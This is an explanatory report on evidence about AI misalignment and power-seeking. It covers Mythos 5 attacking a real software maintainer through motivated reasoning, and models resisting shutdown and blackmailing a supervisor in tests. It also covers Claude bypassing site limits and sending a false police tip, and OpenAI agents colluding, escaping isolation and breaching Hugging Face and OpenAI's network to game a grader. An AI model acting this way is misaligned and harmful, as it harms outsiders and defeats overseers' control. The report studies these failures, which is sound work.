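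Developers might ask the model what people want and train it on the answer. Dragan finds this promising but says it needs more work. In one of her examples, the question is whether a model would make people merely think they were happy if real happiness was too hard to provide. The model answered no when asked for yes or no and an explanation, because the happiness would be fake, but it answered yes when asked only for yes or no.

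OpenAI tried to target human intent more directly in October 2026, when it made faithfulness to that intent the foundation of its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. Models should serve what people value, within boundaries that OpenAI sets, and instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. The coding model's goal left this out. But a document affects a model's goals only through training, and a grader judging whether work was faithful to a person's intent can make the same mistake as the restaurant customer. OpenAI is also exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter.

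### What a model says and what it does

An incident in July 2026 let researchers compare a model's judgements about harm with its conduct. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had set Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

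In the most serious run, the model attacked a software project and its maintainer, an incident Christiano described in his Toronto lectures. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attack did no real-world harm. In its first account of the incident, UK AISI could not be certain when the model had understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it had believed it was in a fictional test.

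Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried to answer that question with a simulated replay in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took the summary of earlier work that the model relied on just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise. They then either let the model continue its task or interrupted it to ask about the situation.

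With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still attempted the attack or prepared for it in all 25 trials. The researchers found a similar gap between answers and actions in six of the seven models they compared, though its size depended on the question. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in only three models, all from Anthropic.

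A model can give the right moral answer to a direct question and still fail to act on it during a task, which GPT-4o's refusal could not reveal. However, Mythos 5 differed somewhat from the salesman, who knows all along that the customer does not need the warranty. During the task, it often stated on poor grounds that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it took a file written for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a staged character, although many human programmers use such assistants. In some answers, it used its knowledge that the attack would be wrong to justify going ahead. It argued that no responsible exercise would require an attack on a stranger, so the maintainer could not be a stranger.

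Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid justification, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training caused it by favouring whatever conclusions let a model finish its task. Their evidence for this is indirect, since they lacked details of the training. If they are right, the failure lies partly in what the model believes while it works, and more knowledge of human values would not fix it. The failure may also be harder for other systems to catch. In a similar incident, Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

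When the researchers also added a section telling Mythos 5 not to attack, it went ahead in only 3 of 25 attempts. This direct prohibition influenced the model far more than the facts about who would suffer.

The researchers also ran eight models through 100 similar simulated exercises to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
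|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's later models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2 per cent of its attempts. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say how much of the improvement would hold outside a test. OpenAI's models got worse from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, but Astra stated in 89 per cent of its attempts that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it might behave differently in a real exercise. GPT-5.5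 had a clean record, but it usually stopped because of obstacles rather than scruples, which makes that record less reassuring.

### Does safety require human-like motives?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current methods will not produce systems that care about what people want. On Carlsmith's reading, they expect training to leave an AI with a mix of strange drives that happened to earn high reward. The world such a system would most want would be worthless to people, and a superintelligence could take over and create it.

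Carlsmith doubts that the drives need to be so strange. Models learn human concepts such as honesty and helpfulness from the text they first train on, so they already have these concepts when later training shapes their goals. Yudkowsky and Soares often compare AI training to evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes but produced creatures that want other things. But evolution could not have given early humans the goal of genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. Carlsmith grants that a system can have a concept without being motivated by it, and finds it quite plausible that current models' motives are alien in important ways.

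His main answer is that an AI with alien motives can still be safe. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that a future optimised extremely hard for slightly wrong values would be nearly worthless. That would rule out letting a machine run the world as it sees fit, but he thinks developers should instead aim for systems that follow instructions and reject opportunities to go rogue. Such a system needs to respond correctly only in the dangerous situations it actually meets. He compares it to an image classifier, which can be reliable enough for practical use even though it makes some mistakes no human would.

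The motives he has in mind concern actions rather than results. An agent that refuses to lie will not tell one lie now to prevent itself from telling five later. Similarly, an instruction-following system would choose each action based on whether that action follows its instructions. It would let people shut it down even though it could then follow no further instructions, whereas a system that maximised its own obedience over time would resist.

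Yudkowsky and Soares agree that obedient systems are a better first aim than perfect ones, but expect the attempt to fail. One reason they give is that a system with a great many drives is likely to have at least one that is open-ended, meaning that more matter and energy would always satisfy it a little better. If each of 20 independent drives had a 10 per cent chance of being open-ended, the chance that at least one was would be about 88 per cent. Carlsmith replies that inhibition and aversion to failure could still outweigh this reason to take over, unless a takeover would be easy. He thinks it is a poor assumption that takeover would be easy for the moderately capable systems that he hopes will help make later ones safe.

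Carlsmith takes more seriously the worry that developers will deliberately make systems ambitious, because customers want results that take months or years. A system pursuing a distant result will keep looking for ways around any rule that blocks it, and may find a harmful route that the rule does not cover. Strange motives also make it harder to predict how a system will apply its rules in a new situation. Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, calls it extremely dangerous to rely on machines that are smarter than people and have alien motives. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that this could work, but he shares their alarm at having to try it.

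The UK findings give his proposal some support, since an explicit prohibition usually stopped Mythos 5. They also expose a weakness, because a rule about actions protects people only if the system describes its actions correctly. Mythos 5 could treat an attack on a stranger as permissible by deciding that the stranger was part of the exercise. Its motive wasn't especially alien either, since Järviniemi and colleagues think it was probably just trying to complete the task. Opus 5 came closer to what Carlsmith wants when, in one of the simulated exercises, it rejected an attack on an outsider as "categorically out of scope and not something I will do".

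## Do current AI systems seek power or resist shutdown?

In the UK exercise, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project to finish its task. A model can break rules like this without generally seeking access, resources or continued operation. Such behaviour would support the instrumental convergence thesis only if it appeared in systems with different goals, without a prompt suggesting it, and because it helped achieve those goals.

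The same behaviour can have other causes. A model may be imitating the many stories in its training text in which an AI fights to survive. It may treat the situation as a game and play the role that seems to fit. Its instructions may also conflict without making clear which takes priority.

Experimenters can separate some of these explanations by changing one feature at a time. For example, a model that resists shutdown only because it has a task to finish should stop resisting once the task is done, while a model that values its own survival should keep resisting.

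### Shutdown in the middle of a task

The best-known test comes from Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes how Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned the model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model still answered later problems. The three most capable models, o3 and GPT-5 from OpenAI and Grok 4 from xAI, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

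When the prompt also told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even at the expense of its task lowered its rate only slightly, to 67 per cent. Telling it that this instruction took priority over all others lowered the rate to 2 per cent.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that unclear instructions explained much of the effect. The models had orders both to solve the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent this. In a similar set-up, Gemini 2.5 Pro often wondered in its written reasoning whether getting past the shutdown notice was the real puzzle. When the researchers made clear that shutdown came first, and what the model should do to comply, Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs. So did o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each.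 The result was the same when the prompt added that a newer model would replace the one being tested. (A thousand runs without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 in 1,000.)

In another version, the researchers kept the original instructions but asked for shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time. This is strong evidence against a general wish to survive, at least in those models, because shutdown is just as final after the task as during it. A Palisade researcher has since said that both teams attribute the resistance largely to a drive to complete the task.

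The coffee robot would behave the same way, since it has no reason to resist being switched off once it has delivered the coffee. The explanation from unclear instructions therefore conflicts less with instrumental convergence than it first appears to. Unclear instructions left the models to choose between finishing the task and stopping, and the most capable ones usually chose to finish, which required them to stay on.

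GPT-5's reason to stay on was weak, though, since a sentence or two of instruction could outweigh it. Thorstad gives the similar example of his dog, which wants to eat something foul it picks up on a walk but drops it when asked. Whether the effect of these instructions on GPT-5 is reassuring depends on how well such requests work in other situations. The instructions that worked best mentioned shutdown explicitly, and nobody can list in advance every useful step that a capable system should not take.

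Thorstad adds that the maths problems involved no significant harm, that this was one study of one task, and that most of the resistance that remained after clear instructions came from Grok 4. The last point is only partly reassuring, because the models that resisted most without instructions to comply were also the most capable of the thirteen.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

In one of Anthropic's 2025 tests of "agentic misalignment", Claude 4 read invented emails which revealed that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In a summary reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic reported that models from every major provider it tested showed some willingness to do harmful things when they had enough autonomy and met obstacles to their goals.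 These included corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, actions that could lead to someone's death. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

In one control, Anthropic gave the models no explicit goal and told them that the replacement system had exactly the same goals. Most of them still blackmailed the executive. This bears on why they did it, because a pure paperclip maximiser should welcome a more capable successor that also maximises paperclips.

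Some models doubted in their reasoning that the successor really had the same priorities, which would give them an instrumental reason to resist. Others asserted that self-preservation was critical, or invented a rule that permitted it. Anthropic could not say how much of the resistance came from a desire to survive, from bad reasoning or from suspicion of the set-up. Taken at face value, the control is evidence against the idea that the models resisted because replacement would harm their goals.

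Imitation, rather than instrumental reasoning, is a plausible explanation for Claude's blackmail threats. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic now believes the behaviour originated in internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. The company says newer models no longer show it.

Blackmail by a model could do just as much harm whether the model is imitating fiction or pursuing a goal, but the two explanations lead to different predictions. If the model is imitating fiction, blackmail should become more common as the scenario looks more like a thriller, and different training text should reduce it. If blackmail is a means to a goal, it should depend on how much shutdown would set back that goal, and a more capable model should rediscover it whatever fiction it was trained on.

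Fortune (2026) describes a University of California study in which models acted to protect other models, and did so more often when they knew other models were present. The researchers suggest the models may be copying human concern for others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Protecting another model would not normally help a model with its own task, so this finding is also easier to explain by imitation than by instrumental convergence.

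In later, more mundane case studies by Anthropic, agents altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. Such acts can undermine oversight, but none gives an agent much power.

### Changing the tendency with a sentence

The 2025 paper *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* introduces a benchmark called InstrumentalEval and uses it to compare models trained by reinforcement learning with other models. Its 76 written scenarios give a model chances to avoid shutdown, copy itself, escape monitoring or gain unauthorised access. Differences between models' results may reflect their training, but they may also reflect how each model responds to the wording of the scenarios.

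Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, measured how much a prompt's wording affects a model's answers. He added one of two short endings to each prompt. One told the model to prioritise completing its objective without interruption and to preserve its ability to act. The other required it to be open and to comply with human overrides. GPT-5.2 then judged whether each answer proposed or endorsed a strategy such as deception or avoiding shutdown.

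| Qwen3 model | Answers with such a strategy, after the first ending | After the second ending |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, text prediction only | 66% | 24% |
| 30 billion, text prediction only | 60% | 25% |
| 4 billion, trained to follow instructions | 72% | 4% |
| 30 billion, trained to follow instructions | 82% | 3% |
| 4 billion, trained for long reasoning | 82% | 10% |
| 30 billion, trained for long reasoning | 73% | 4% |

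The high figures are poor evidence for instrumental convergence, because the first ending is close to an instruction to behave that way. The comparison also leaves out prompts with no ending added, so it does not show how often the behaviour occurs naturally. It does show that training a model to follow instructions makes the tendency much easier to suppress. The same training may also make the tendency easier to bring out, which matters for models that anyone can download and instruct.

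In the compliant condition, the larger trained models scored slightly lower than the smaller ones. For the two models trained to follow instructions, the gap is a single answer, and Hoscilowicz warns against reading much into differences of a few points. The test also scores what models write about a scenario, and a model's conduct may not match its answers. Mythos 5, for example, often judged an attack harmful and carried it out anyway.

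### Claude on live websites

Real incidents are less artificial than these tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of action. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed limits on its tool for fetching web pages. In most cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

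Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, in which it claimed to remember seeing someone who matched a description.

Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than the security incidents it reported in July and September. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has cut live web access for internal evaluations.

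Being able to run commands on a server or read paid data would help with many goals. But none of the four categories involves keeping access after a task or collecting access that no task required. They are better evidence of persistence at one task than of power-seeking, and the false tip gave Claude no power. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an earlier search that supports the same conclusion. Automated monitoring of transcripts from recent internal evaluations found models exploiting misconfigured test environments. In the evaluations that ran inside the company's isolation software, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach outside resources.

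### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is harder to explain as persistence alone. It arose from OpenAI's tests of hacking ability on the ExploitGym benchmark. In each task, an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string of characters. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and some may have no known solution.

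OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without the internet, but they found ways to leave each other messages and get online. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 per cent were copies of an unreleased research model, and most or all of the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, calling the incident "possibly the first of its kind".

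Most of the agents had already found the right answers to their tasks by cheating. But they believed that the grader would also check how they had found the answers, and they hoped that Hugging Face's systems would contain clues about the grader. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

METR used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined when the attack was growing fastest. An agent could have several reasons, and METR had no time to check the classifications in detail.

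| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details in general | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two reasons are about passing a particular test. The third is closer to the general-purpose means that Omohundro and Bostrom described. OpenAI writes that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to pursue access, information and credentials that might be useful to the "collective", the agents' word for themselves. Nobody at OpenAI had asked for this, but METR found that agents often had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help them and were broadly hoping to find something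 interesting to share.

The agents' discussions still suggest that they sought access as a means to a goal. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. If the agents had sought access for its own sake, those with solvable tasks should have sought it too. The comparison is imperfect, because an agent that solves its task finishes early and has less time to look around.

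The agents' attitude to their own survival also fits an instrumental account. Their joint research often needed volunteers for experiments that were likely to end the volunteer's run or ruin its task. METR describes one agent that still had a very large budget but believed it had already lost its chance of passing, and concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent with a drive to survive would have refused, but one that wanted to keep running only to pass its test had little left to lose. This does not explain why it wanted to help the others, though METR found that many agents expressed a wish to help their peers even to their own detriment.

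This is the best evidence so far that AI systems pursue convergent means outside an experiment designed to elicit that behaviour. It is weaker evidence that agents with different goals do so, because nearly all the agents were copies of one model trying to satisfy the same grader, even though their tasks varied. A researcher also told METR that training had taught agents to collaborate in some cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from strangers. A shared habit from training could therefore produce much of the same behaviour, which gives some support to Arepo's complaint about using the thesis to interpret the attack.

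OpenAI's investigation suggests that the habit came from training. During a training run that contributed to the research model, attempts to search for hidden files and probe the limits of tools became more common, and training then reinforced them. Unauthorised communication between agents also increased. Developers can therefore teach a model to look for access by rewarding results, without giving it a goal that mentions access.

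### From access to control

The evidence for goal pursuit is now fairly good for some agents on long, difficult tasks, especially when their developers have left safeguards off. Catastrophic goal pursuit is the stronger claim that agents would continue until people permanently lost control, and success at a difficult task is little evidence for it. Thorstad points out that an existential catastrophe would greatly hinder many goals, so an agent that has a reason to avoid shutdown during a maths test may no longer have one when avoiding shutdown would lead to disaster. Evidence for the stronger claim would have to come from situations in which the agent understands that far more is at stake.

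Some of the Hugging Face agents raised ethical concerns, and a few refused to take part. One continued the intrusion but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset on the grounds that it would manipulate a real person, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. But METR found that such concerns rarely limited what agents did. Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none tried to.

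The agents also responded to human oversight in mixed ways. They worked hard to deceive an automated grader they imagined, but METR found only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from people. When Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, some of the remaining agents noted that they had lost access and waited, or told the others. But between 13 and 19 July, agents broke further into OpenAI's network, and they had administrator control of a research cluster by the time the company began stopping the runs.

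OpenAI has since found that the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure in these tests can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This suggests that people can still contain agents like these, as long as they apply the safeguards everywhere. METR's investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in different circumstances, and the risk of catastrophic goal pursuit depends on the answer.
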